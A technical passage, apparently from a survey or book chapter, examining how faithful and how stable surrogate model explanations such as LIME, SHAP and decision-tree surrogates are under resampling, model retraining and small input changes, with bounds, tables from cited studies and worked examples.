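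Fidelity and reproducibility can also differ in the opposite direction from that seen in the simulated trees. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose in *ϕ-Table* that anyone explaining a model with a linear surrogate should report both. They select the most important features by SHAP value, fit a linear formula to the model's outputs and refit it on 50 random resamples of the same inputs. Their stability score is the average of $1/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the distance between the refitted and original coefficients, relative to the size of the original ones. The table shows the averages for random forests on seven datasets.

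| Dataset | Fidelity (R-squared) | Coefficient stability |
|---|---|---|
| Combined cycle power plant | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| Air quality | 0.957 | 0.933 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.928 | 0.890 |
| California housing | 0.777 | 0.641 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.625 | 0.924 |
| Concrete strength | 0.596 | 0.892 |
| Bike sharing | 0.400 | 0.887 |

The bike-sharing surrogate leaves 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs unexplained, compared with only 7% for the energy efficiency surrogate, but its coefficients are almost as stable. The California surrogate has nearly twice the fidelity of the bike-sharing one, but its coefficients changed by an average of 65% of their original size.

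Kim and colleagues also prove that neither quantity guarantees the other. Their example of an unfaithful surrogate with a stable coefficient uses the model $f(x) = ax + b(x^2 - 1)$, with $x$ symmetric around zero and of variance 1. The best linear surrogate has slope $a$, and a large enough sample will give a fitted slope as close to $a$ as one likes. But if $x$ is normal, $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the surrogate's R-squared is only $1/19$, or about 5%.

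For the reverse case, they take a model that adds two features with correlation $\rho$. A linear surrogate can match it perfectly, but a small error in the measured relationship between features and outputs can be magnified by $1/(1-\rho)$ in the coefficients. Refitting alone wouldn't cause such an error if the surrogate matches the model exactly, because every sample then gives the same coefficients, provided that the features aren't perfectly correlated. If the match is slightly imperfect, the coefficients can vary widely between samples. With a fidelity of 0.99, a correlation of 0.999 and 100 inputs, each coefficient would be about 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.22, assuming that the remaining error is unrelated to the features, so one analyst could report 0.7 and 0.3, and another 0.3 and 0.7.

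Local surrogates show the gap between stability and fidelity even more clearly. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network's predictions on eight datasets with three kinds of local surrogate: LIME's linear formula, an ordinary decision tree and a "neural" decision tree whose splits are gradual instead of abrupt. They measured stability as the cosine similarity between repeated explanations of the same input. The linear surrogates had a stability of at least 0.98 on every dataset, but their fidelity (R-squared) ranged from 0.24 to 0.89. For California housing, stability was 0.999 and fidelity was 0.297, so an auditor who checked only stability would have missed the poor fit.

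Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute this to the rigidity of a linear formula, which can't follow the model closely enough to vary much. A surrogate that ignored the model and always returned the same rule would be perfectly stable. Their neural trees had higher fidelity than the linear formulas on seven of the eight datasets, but lower stability on all eight. On images of handwritten digits, the neural trees had a fidelity of 0.577, compared with 0.243 for the linear formulas, and a stability of 0.816, compared with 0.980. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that some variation between runs may help in finding the most faithful explanation, but this benefits only a user who runs the method repeatedly and compares the results. Ordinary trees had a stability of 0.999 and a fidelity of 0.890 on the California data, so a surrogate can be both stable and faithful.

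A larger sample brings the fitted surrogate closer to the best one in the chosen family on the chosen distribution of inputs, but even the best one may describe the model badly. With unlimited samples, LIME would be perfectly reproducible, but at a narrow kernel width its output might still contain almost no information about the model. Fixing the random seed also makes any method reproducible without making its output more informative.

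Reproducibility also depends on the procedure used to build the tree. On the breast cancer data, the 2022 method began its tree with the radius of the nuclei in 94% of runs, while the four most common approximation trees in the same study all began with the perimeter. Radius and perimeter are nearly interchangeable here, but a reader who saw only the first result might conclude that the forest relies more on radius. The reader would learn more about the forest from seeing the runner-up at each question, with the estimated chance that a new sample would choose it, than from a tree built with a million artificial inputs to resolve the near-tie the same way every time. Even a tree that recurs in every run describes only this forest, since training a new forest on other patients could produce a different tree.

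## What happens when the underlying model is retrained

*Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences* (Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital system in Connecticut that retrains its model of patient mortality every six months and plans to shorten the interval to three or four months. After each retraining, an analyst who fitted a surrogate to the old model needs to know whether that surrogate also describes the new model, and whether a surrogate fitted to the new model would resemble the old one. The answers can differ, because a decision tree fitted to the old model may match the new model well even though a refitted tree would have different splits.

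### How far the old surrogate can be from the new model

Let $f_1$ be the old model, $f_2$ the new one and $g$ the surrogate fitted to $f_1$. Write $\text{dis}(g, f)$ for the share of inputs on which $g$ and $f$ give different labels, so that label fidelity is $1 - \text{dis}(g, f)$. Wherever $g$ and $f_2$ differ, at least one of them must also differ from $f_1$. The disagreement between $g$ and $f_2$ therefore can't exceed the sum of the other two disagreements. This is the triangle inequality, and applying it again with the roles exchanged gives a lower limit:

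$$|\text{dis}(g, f_1) - \text{dis}(f_1, f_2)| \;\leq\; \text{dis}(g, f_2) \;\leq\; \text{dis}(g, f_1) + \text{dis}(f_1, f_2)$$

Suppose the surrogate matches the old model on 92% of inputs, and the old and new models agree on 95%. The surrogate then disagrees with the new model on at least 8% − 5% = 3% of inputs and at most 8% + 5% = 13%, so its fidelity to the new model is between 87% and 97%.

With only two labels, the exact value depends on how many of the changed inputs the surrogate and the old model labeled differently, because the new model agrees with the surrogate on those inputs.

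| Changed inputs where the surrogate already differed | Fidelity to the new model |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 8% (changes unrelated to the surrogate's errors) | 87.8% |
| Half | 92% |
| All | 97% |

Fidelity rises only if the surrogate disagreed with the old model on more than half of the inputs whose predictions changed. In the bank example, if retraining flipped the model's prediction for applicant 5 instead of applicant 4, the tree's fidelity would rise from 90% to 100%.

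An auditor who can query the new model should measure the fidelity directly. The bound is useful when she can't, for instance because the bank tells her only how many decisions changed. If she knows only that both versions are 95% accurate on the same data, she can infer that they agree on at least 90% of it and that the surrogate's fidelity is at least 82%. The guaranteed fidelity falls with each retraining, to 72% after four updates that each change 5% of the labels.

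All these percentages must be measured on the same inputs. Banks often retrain because their applicants have changed, and a fidelity of 92% on last year's applicants can't be used in a calculation for this year's.

For numerical outputs, root mean squared differences satisfy the triangle inequality, and the resulting bound on R-squared is much looser. Suppose the surrogate has an R-squared of 0.92 against the old model, the new model has an R-squared of 0.95 against the old model, and the two models' outputs have the same variance. The root mean squared differences are then $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$ and $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ standard deviations. Their sum is about 0.51, which guarantees the surrogate an R-squared of only 0.74 against the new model.

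A stale surrogate matters most when customers receive explanations from it. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes using a black box to make decisions in production and a surrogate tree to explain them. If a bank updates the model but not the tree, and fidelity drops to 87%, then 13 in 100 applicants get an explanation for the opposite of the decision they received.

### When a new surrogate should look different

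A surrogate should change when the model's behaviour changes and otherwise stay the same. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) accepts interpreting a surrogate in place of the black box if the two are highly similar. By that standard, a tree fitted before retraining and one fitted after may both be acceptable interpretations of the new model, even if they share no splits.

Comparing the old tree with a new one is not enough to detect a change in the model, because refitting to the same model can change the tree completely, as the depression questionnaire showed. The analyst can instead fit, say, 20 surrogates to each version of the model and check whether surrogates of the same version are more alike than surrogates of different versions. If two surrogates of the same version share 60% of their features on average, and two surrogates of different versions share 58%, there is little sign that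 the model changed. If the figures are 90% and 60%, the model probably changed.

Another precaution is to send the same artificial inputs to both versions of the model. A fitting method without random steps will then return the same surrogate if the versions give the same outputs, so any difference between the surrogates must come from the model. Near-ties are still a problem, because a few changed labels can reverse the order of two questions.

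The parameter-randomisation test checks for explanations that stay the same although the model has changed, whereas these precautions guard against surrogates that change without reason. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's prediction. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and explains the same inputs again. An explanation that barely changes can't have depended on what the network learned, because the random weights have erased it. A method that only traces the outlines of objects would fail the test, as would one that always returns the same explanation.

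Most surrogates should easily pass a test that randomizes the model's weights, because analysts fit them to the model's outputs, which change with the weights. LIME may fail at a very narrow kernel width, where its coefficients are close to zero for any model. A target model trained on the true labels, as in most of Dhurandhar and colleagues' experiments, may also change very little, because the network only affects how much each example counts in training.

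Passing the test is weak evidence of fidelity, because a surrogate that uses the wrong one of two correlated features would also change if someone scrambled the network. Retraining usually changes a network less than scrambling does, and a surrogate can miss these smaller changes. A more demanding test could build on Liu and Yang's stroke models with planted flaws. An analyst could fit one surrogate to the original model and another to a flawed copy, then check whether the flaw is the main difference between the two surrogates.

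### LIME and feature attributions after a data shift

*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical reason for wanting explanations to stay the same when a model is retrained. For example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her mainly because of her low salary. She earns more and applies again, but the bank has retrained its model, and her credit score now matters more.

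Their theory concerns feature attributions, which are lists of importance scores for the features, and not surrogate models. The attribution they analyse is the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with each feature. They first limit how far the network's weights $\theta$ can move when it continues training on new data, then how far the gradients can move as a result:

$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \leq \sqrt{\frac{L \, d(D_1, D_2)}{\gamma}} + C$$

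$$\mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla f_1(x) - \nabla f_2(x)\| \leq K \, \|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|$$

The distance $d$ between the datasets comes from pairing their records as closely as possible. $L$ limits how sharply the old model's loss changes with the inputs, and $\gamma$ is the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. $C$ is a constant that Meyer and colleagues expect to be small, and $K$ measures how strongly the gradients depend on the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, $K$ is smaller if the weights are small and the activation function is smooth. Larger weight decay and smoother activation functions should therefore make explanations more stable. Meyer and colleagues point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

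They tested the predictions on networks with five layers of 50 units. In one experiment, they trained a network on life-expectancy data from before 2012, then trained another on the full dataset from the same initial weights. The table shows how much the gradients changed on average, what share of the top features remained among the top features with the same sign, and how accurate the retrained network was.

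| Weight decay | Change in gradients | Leading features kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.295 | 63% | 93.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.150 | 64% | 93.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 73% | 92.5% |

The strongest weight decay reduced the change in the gradients by 99%, but the share of leading features kept rose by only ten percentage points. Weight decay tends to make gradients smaller, which probably accounts for much of the reduction. An applicant who reads a list of reasons would notice only the ten-point improvement in the features kept.

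Meyer and colleagues also tested LIME, which does fit a surrogate, so their study is the most direct evidence here on refitting after retraining. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training data, retrained the network and explained the same test inputs again. The table covers the HELOC data on loan applicants, with 23 features, and the Adult data on incomes, with six. "Shared" is the average share of the five leading features that appear in both explanations with the same sign. "Identical" is the share of inputs for which all five match. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input.

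| Method | HELOC: shared | HELOC: identical | Adult: shared | Adult: identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 66% | 7% | 97% | 84% |
| SHAP | 70% | 9% | 84% | 32% |
| Gradients | 55% | 1% | 85% | 38% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% | 98% | 94% |

The Adult results look better partly because any two sets of five features out of six have at least four in common. (The paper reports two conflicting sets of LIME results for the life-expectancy data, so the table leaves them out.)

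Only 7% of the loan applicants got the same five reasons from LIME before and after retraining. The table has no baseline for running LIME twice on the same network, and in the sepsis example rerunning it alone changed most of the features. Meyer and colleagues attribute LIME's lower stability mostly to the number of samples, so the 7% reflects both retraining and sampling. The study also doesn't report LIME's fidelity, so it is unclear whether the old explanations still described the new network.

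In an appendix, Meyer and colleagues repeat the test with tree-based models, in experiments they call preliminary. Explanations were generally much more stable for random forests than for single trees. For boosted trees, LIME's explanations sometimes seemed to become more similar as the noise increased. Noise from LIME's own sampling might explain this odd result.

*On The Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018) examines decision trees, rule-based classifiers and linear models, so it is closer to the case of global surrogates. It finds that different training data or design choices can produce different models, and recommends a "stability impact assessment" for anyone who uses such models to hold a black box to account. But it studies how the interpretable models themselves are learned, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining a black box underneath them.

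### Backward compatibility

Software is backward compatible if a new version still works for users of the old one. Matsuno (2024), in *Backward Compatibility in Attributive Explanation and Enhanced Model Training Method*, extends the idea to explanations with a measure called BCX. Let $B$ be the set of inputs that both versions predict correctly, and let $e_1(x)$ and $e_2(x)$ be the two explanations of input $x$. Then

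$$\text{BCX} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} \text{Agree}(e_1(x), e_2(x))$$

The agreement score can be the share of top features that the explanations have in common, optionally counting only features whose ranks and signs match. Matsuno restricts the average to correct predictions because preserving the explanation of a mistake has little value.

In classification, a useful side effect of this restriction is that BCX measures how much explanations change where decisions did not, because two versions that are both right about an input give it the same label. But the restriction leaves out inputs on which both versions make the same mistake. In the bank example, applicant 9 would have repaid, but the model predicts default. If the new version does too, BCX excludes her, although she has more reason than most to want a consistent explanation. Averaging over all inputs for which both versions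 make the same prediction would include her and wouldn't require the true outcomes.

Matsuno's experiments use SHAP values, not surrogate models. BCX would also work for a linear surrogate, whose coefficients can serve as importance scores. A global linear surrogate has the same coefficients for every input, so BCX would reduce to a single comparison.

BCX can also become part of the training objective. The new model then minimizes its prediction error plus $\lambda$ times a smooth substitute for the disagreement between the explanations. Matsuno tried this on eight datasets, training the old model on 200 records and the new one on those and 800 more. A larger $\lambda$ usually made the explanations more compatible and the predictions worse. On one dataset, setting $\lambda$ to 100 often gave the new model a larger error than the old one. On the two datasets with the most features, 123 and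 300, the penalty improved both compatibility and accuracy, perhaps because it kept the new model from fitting noise.

All the records in these experiments came from the same distribution. Matsuno acknowledges that aligning a new model with the old one may not be reasonable after a severe shift.

With more than two versions, one can average the agreement between each version and the next into an index of temporal consistency. This index can hide gradual change. If one of the five leading features is replaced each quarter, the agreement is 80% every time, but after five quarters none of the original features may be left. Also comparing each version with the first would reveal this. The index also needs a baseline without retraining, because in Ozechi's study of card fraud, feature rankings varied between periods even though the detector stayed the same.

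### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Retraining can produce a different model even if the data stays the same. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained the same network repeatedly with different random seeds, dropout rates or orders of the training data. To compare two of the networks, they trained a classifier to identify which one an attribution came from. If the classifier's accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the pair is $1 - 2|M - 0.5|$, which is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For networks that recognize handwritten digits, the classifier was right about 97% to 98% of the time, so the consistency was about 5%. Consistency averaged 33% across all their networks, compared with 94% for kernel methods such as the support vector machine.

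This measure detects differences between explanations regardless of whether they matter. If one network's attributions were always very slightly higher for a single pixel, a classifier could learn to separate the two networks' explanations perfectly, and consistency would be zero even though a person would see no difference.

*EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) tests whether the explanations of equally accurate models form distinct groups. The method trains a model 1,000 times on the same data, computes a SHAP importance score for each feature, and clusters the lists of scores. It too covers attributions, not surrogates. The study uses the breast cancer records and the COMPAS dataset on reoffending.

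For logistic regression, Bensmail varied the strength of the penalty on large coefficients and found two groups of explanations in each of ten train-test splits of both datasets. Mean accuracy was 96% to 98% for breast cancer and 68% to 70% for reoffending, and nearly the same in both groups. In a control with a fixed penalty, all 1,000 explanations fell into one group. This result was guaranteed because the solver has no random steps and returns the same model every time.

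The two groups may not really be separate, because the algorithm subtracts the average explanation from each explanation and rescales the results to the same length before clustering. If the explanations were spread evenly along a straight line, this step would turn them into two points, one for each side of the average. Bensmail's explanations lie along a curve, where the effect would be weaker but could still create groups.

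Bensmail also reports that nearly equal penalties can lead to different groups, and takes this as a sign of distinct explanations. The result is hard to reconcile with the method, since penalized logistic regression has a single solution for each penalty, and that solution changes gradually with the penalty. Matching runs to the wrong recorded penalties could produce the same pattern.

Comparing individual predictions is more informative. In one split of the breast cancer data, Bensmail took a representative model from each group and applied both to about 170 test cases. Their predicted probabilities of cancer differed by more than 0.1 in 76 cases and by more than 0.3 in 15. For one patient with a malignant tumour, one model gave a probability of 0.72 and the other gave 0.04. The models were equally accurate but behaved differently, so faithful surrogates for them would have to differ too.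 A fairer test of whether explanations change without reason would compare models that agree on individual predictions.

Random forests also gave two clusters of explanations, although their predictions for individual patients differed less. Bensmail warns against averaging explanations over many runs, because the average can fall where few or no models lie. Averaging the coefficients of surrogates fitted to successive versions of the model carries the same risk.

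### Keeping successive models alike

If equally accurate models give different explanations, one remedy is to choose each new model so that it resembles the last. Bertsimas and colleagues divide the data into $B$ batches, each of which adds newer records to the previous one, and look for a sequence of models that changes as little as possible:

$$\min_{f_1, \dots, f_B} \sum_{b=1}^{B-1} d(f_b, f_{b+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f_b) \leq (1+\alpha) \min_f L(f)$$

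Here $d$ measures the difference between two models, $L$ is the prediction error on the relevant batch and $\alpha$ is the tolerated increase in error. In practice, Bertsimas and colleagues train a set of candidate models for each batch and drop those whose error is too high. Choosing one candidate from each set is then a shortest-path problem that a computer can solve quickly, with the differences between models as distances.

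For decision trees, $d$ compares the paths from the root to the leaves. Each path defines a range for every feature and a prediction, and an algorithm finds the closest match between the two trees' paths. Two trees with the same splits in a different order can therefore have a distance of zero if their leaves cover the same ranges. This would also be a good way to compare surrogate trees before and after retraining, since a harmless change in the order of splits wouldn't increase the distance.

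The experiments used hospital records of 168,815 patients, American school photographs from 1930 to 2013, and news headlines. Bertsimas and colleagues report a 30% improvement in stability for a 2% loss of predictive power, but their tables suggest that the loss was usually smaller. With $\alpha = 0.05$, stability improved by 30% on average, and the average loss on test data was 0.6%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 added less than one percentage point to the stability improvement and increased the average loss to 1.9%, almost entirely because of one neural network for the hospital data.

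That network lost 15% of its predictive power, although the tolerance was 10%. This contradicts the claim by Bertsimas and colleagues that the actual loss is always well below the tolerance. The tolerance applies to the data used to choose the models, so it doesn't guarantee anything about later patients.

More stable models don't necessarily have much more stable explanations. For the hospital's boosted trees, Bertsimas and colleagues chose a sequence of models in which one measure of feature importance changed slowly. The SHAP values, a different measure, changed by 0.081 on average between successive models, compared with 0.086 when they chose the best available model each time.

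The main objection to these methods is that they keep explanations stable by constraining the model. A model that was never retrained would have perfectly consistent explanations, and so would a model trained with such strong weight decay that it gave every applicant the same score. If the economy changes and a bank keeps its model close to last year's, the explanations may accurately describe a model that is out of date.

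The constraint is easier to justify when many models predict equally well, because the bank has to choose one of them anyway. Choosing the one closest to the old model spares customers a change without making predictions worse on average. But predictions may still be worse for a small group, such as recent immigrants whom only the new data cover well, so the bank should also check the error for such groups.

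Matsuno's method trains the model to produce particular SHAP values, so consistent explanations are weaker evidence that the model still works in the same way. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered models to produce explanations of their choice without losing accuracy.

An analyst could leave the model unconstrained and apply the idea of a slowly varying sequence to the surrogates instead. For each version of the model, she would fit many candidate trees, keep those with nearly the highest fidelity and choose the sequence that changes least. If the best tree disagrees with the model on 8% of inputs and $\alpha$ is 0.25, any tree that disagrees on up to 10% would qualify. In this example, fidelity would fall by at most two percentage points on the inputs used for the selection. The method would prevent changes in the surrogate that come only from near-ties in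 fidelity, but the chosen tree might also stay the same after a small but real change in the model.

### Models that agree on all the data

Suppose last quarter's model used income, this quarter's uses postcode, and the two features are so closely linked that both models make the same decision for every applicant on file. The bound then shows that the old surrogate is just as faithful to the new model as to the old one. Refitting the surrogate to the new model's predictions for the same applicants gives the same tree, provided the fitting has no random steps. Neither check reveals that the bank's model now uses postcode instead of income.

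As before, the auditor can find out by inventing applicants whose postcodes don't match their incomes. The retraining changed the model's behaviour on these invented applicants but not on real ones. A surrogate fitted only to real applicants therefore didn't need to change if its purpose is to predict decisions about similar people.

Two networks can agree on every possible input and still compute their answers differently. In the simplest case, one network is a copy of the other with its hidden units and their connections reordered. The copy's weights may be far from the original's, but its outputs and gradients are identical. In a less trivial case, two networks combine debt and missed payments through different intermediate steps but always reach the same result. No surrogate fitted to outputs can distinguish such networks, however many inputs the analyst generates. This does not matter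 if the analyst only wants to know which applicants the bank refuses, but finding out how each network reaches its decisions requires examining its internal activations.

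## Small changes to the input, and whether stability costs fidelity

When LIME gives two almost identical applicants different reasons for being refused, either the model weighs their features differently or LIME has produced a difference that isn't in the model.

### Measuring sensitivity

Write $E(x)$ for the explanation of input $x$, a list with one number for each feature. For LIME, these are the coefficients of the local surrogate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and look for the largest ratio within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. This is the local Lipschitz estimate:

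$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x') - E(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$:

$$\text{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \leq r} \|E(x') - E(x)\|$$

In the bank example, suppose both features range from 0 to 1. One applicant's coefficients are −0.5 for income and 0.3 for debt, and her neighbour's are −0.2 and 0.7. The coefficients differ by 0.3 and 0.4, so the explanations are 0.5 apart. If the applicants are 0.05 apart, the Lipschitz estimate is at least 10 and the max-sensitivity is at least 0.5. If they were 0.01 apart, the first lower bound would rise to 50 and the second would stay at 0.5.

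When an explanation changes discontinuously with the input, as the gradients of many neural networks do, the Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit, while max-sensitivity stays finite. LIME's sampling noise has the same effect. Two runs on the same input already differ, so two runs on nearly identical inputs will too, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between the inputs can make the ratio arbitrarily large. A Lipschitz estimate for LIME therefore means little unless the analyst fixes the random seed or reports how much the explanation varies between runs on the same input.

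Both measures also depend on the scale of the explanation. Halving every coefficient halves both measures, although the ranking of the reasons stays the same. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by first rescaling each explanation to length 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention no such step, so some of the differences they found between methods could be due to scale.

### What happened to LIME

On a toy dataset with two features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network they differed greatly between some neighbouring points. They then trained random forests on standard tabular datasets and searched near each test input for the point whose explanation differed most from that input's. In the Boston housing data, for example, they found two nearly identical inputs with considerably different explanations. Tiny changes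 make no sense for the COMPAS records, which consist of categories, so they compared each person only with similar people in the test set.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The network's confidence barely changed, but LIME's explanations sometimes changed dramatically. All seven methods in the comparison were sensitive to small changes, LIME most of all. They attribute LIME's sensitivity to its scoring a few whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. Gradient maps could also change sharply. For one photograph of a dog, an almost invisible change produced a very different gradient map but moved the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

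They conclude that methods like LIME, which query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than methods based on gradients. Their search tried only 40 neighbours for LIME and SHAP, against 200 for the other methods. This may have understated LIME's sensitivity, since a longer search can only find a larger maximum. Sampling noise could have overstated it, and they report no baseline for that noise. The tabular results are also hard to interpret because a random forest's output changes in steps, so two close inputs on either side of a step may deserve different explanations. Without a measure of fidelity, one can't tell how many of the changes in LIME's explanations were errors.

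### Explanations made of words

For text, an explanation is a ranked list of words, and its measured sensitivity depends heavily on how one compares two lists. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, using LIME and a language model fine-tuned on two datasets, short tweets and patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Their algorithm replaces words with similar ones while keeping the predicted class the same. An attack succeeds if the similarity between the old and new explanations falls to a set threshold.

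In one example, "vomit" became "puked" and "lot" became "lots". The similarity between the two explanations was 0.90, 0.75 or 0.10, depending on the measure. Part of the change was unavoidable, since an explanation can't list a word that is no longer in the text. If an explanation has six words and two are replaced by synonyms, the Jaccard index drops to 4/8 even if LIME treats the synonyms exactly like the originals.

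Burger and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for synonyms, using a standard set of word vectors to measure how close two words are. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded at a 50% similarity threshold, before and after this correction.

| Similarity measure | Tweets: before | Tweets: after | Symptoms: before | Symptoms: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
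| Kendall's tau | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Spearman's footrule adds up how far each word has moved in the list. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, the top two words and so on, and a smaller $p$ gives more weight to the top of the list. Burger and colleagues consider rank-biased overlap the best compromise, although the user has to choose $p$. In the table, LIME's results on the symptom data range from almost always unstable to almost never unstable, depending on the measure.

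Kendall's tau looks extreme partly because of how the study defines it. The usual definition counts the pairs of words whose order has changed, but the paper's formula counts the positions that hold a different word. If the last of six words moves to the top, only 5 of the 15 pairs change order, but all six positions hold a different word.

The corrected figures may be too low. Burger and colleagues rescored attacks that had succeeded under the original measures, so an algorithm that searched with the corrected measure from the start might succeed more often. Word vectors also tend to place related words close together even when they aren't synonyms, which would make some real changes look harmless.

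Images have a similar problem. Chen, Guo and colleagues argue in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that the usual numerical distances between explanations don't match what people perceive, so they measure whether the most important features stay the same.

### Explanations that never change

An explanation method can trivially reach a sensitivity of zero by giving everyone the same explanation, which Yeh and colleagues call vacuous. For example, a bank that told every refused applicant "your income is too low" would have perfectly stable explanations, whatever its model did.

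A global linear surrogate also has zero sensitivity, whether it is faithful, like Eshbaugh's surrogate for insurance costs, or useless, like the one for the artificial data.

High fidelity can limit a surrogate's sensitivity to small changes in the input. Suppose the linear surrogates for two neighbouring applicants both stay within $\varepsilon$ of the model's output while one feature varies over a shared interval of width $w$ and the other features stay fixed. The surrogates then differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ at each end of the interval, so their coefficients for that feature differ by at most $4\varepsilon/w$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is 0.1 when $w = 0.4$, but 2 when $w = 0.02$, which hardly restricts the coefficients. Fidelity and stability therefore rise together if the surrogates are accurate over a wide shared region, but a very local surrogate can be faithful and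 still change sharply from one applicant to the next.

### A model that forces a trade-off

Some models change direction so abruptly that no linear formula fits them well over a wide region. The simplest example is $f(x) = |x|$, whose slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. An explanation that reports the exact slope has to jump at zero. To make it more stable, one can average the slope over a window that extends a distance $h$ to either side:

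$$E_h(x) = \frac{|x+h| - |x-h|}{2h} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x \leq -h \\ x/h & \text{if } -h < x < h \\ 1 & \text{if } x \geq h \end{cases}$$

The explanation now rises steadily from −1 to 1 at a rate of $1/h$, which is its Lipschitz constant. But averaging introduces an error near zero. The area between the averaged slope and the true slope consists of two triangles, each with base $h$ and height 1, so the total slope error is $h$.

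| Half-width $h$ | Sensitivity $1/h$ | Total slope error $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Any explanation that changes at a rate of at most $L$ needs a distance of at least $2/L$ to get from −1 to 1, and the smallest possible error over that distance is $1/L$. Halving $L$ therefore doubles the smallest possible error.

Local surrogates have the same trade-off. If an analyst uses least squares to fit a line to inputs spread evenly over the window, the line's slope has a sensitivity of $1.5/h$ and a total error of $0.75h$. C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features, draws its inputs from a normal distribution around $x$. With unlimited samples, its coefficients equal the average gradient under that distribution, so it gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad with the same noise. For $|x|$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the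 sensitivity is about $0.8/\sigma$ and the total error is about $1.6\sigma$.

### When smoothing improves both

The result is different if the model is simple and the variation comes from the explanation method. Take a model with a slope of exactly 1 everywhere and a method that returns this slope plus a random error. Averaging 25 such explanations for each input reduces both the typical error and the typical difference between neighbouring inputs' explanations to a fifth. The averaging loses no fidelity because the model's slope never varied.

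Smoothing can also help when the model's own slope varies, provided that the reader cares about larger changes. Yeh and colleagues measure fidelity by asking how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input from $x$ to $x - I$, where $I$ is a random change that the analyst considers meaningful:

$$\text{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top E(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

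Lower infidelity is better. In the $|x|$ example, a step of 1 in either direction from a point just to the right of zero raises the model's output by about 1. The exact slope of 1 predicts a rise for a step to the right and a fall for a step to the left, so its errors are 0 and 2, and its infidelity is 2 when both steps are equally likely. An averaged slope close to zero predicts no change, so it is off by 1 both times and its infidelity is 1. Smoothing therefore halved the explanation's infidelity while moving it away from the true slope.

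Yeh and colleagues construct a model with two features, $a$ and $b$, that shows this even more clearly. Its output stays close to the average of the two, but in narrow alternating stripes it depends only on $a$ or only on $b$. At $a = 20$ and $b = 11.9$, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that $b$ doesn't matter. But increasing $b$ to 15.9 raises the output to 18. The gradient also changes abruptly, to (0, 1) at $b = 12.1$. Averaged over a very large region, the gradient is about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, which correctly predicts the rise from 16 to 18.

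They also smoothed three kinds of explanation for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Integrated gradients average the gradient as the input changes from a blank image to the real one, and guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by leaving out negative signals.

| Explanation | Sensitivity: original | Sensitivity: smoothed | Infidelity: original | Infidelity: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
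| Gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.85 | 0.23 | 4.13 | 1.84 |

Yeh and colleagues report improvements in both measures for all three explanations on three image datasets, though two of their figures are unchanged to two decimal places. They conclude that there need not be a trade-off. Their conclusion concerns small changes to the input, whereas the similar claim for ROPE concerns shifts of a whole population.

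Their results also show that the trade-off returns once an explanation is very faithful. When they chose the explanation that minimizes infidelity on the digits, infidelity fell to 0.51, but sensitivity was 0.35, higher than for any of the smoothed explanations. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the most faithful explanation was the least stable. Smoothing worked well on explanations whose infidelity was far from the minimum. As they widened the smoothing window from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

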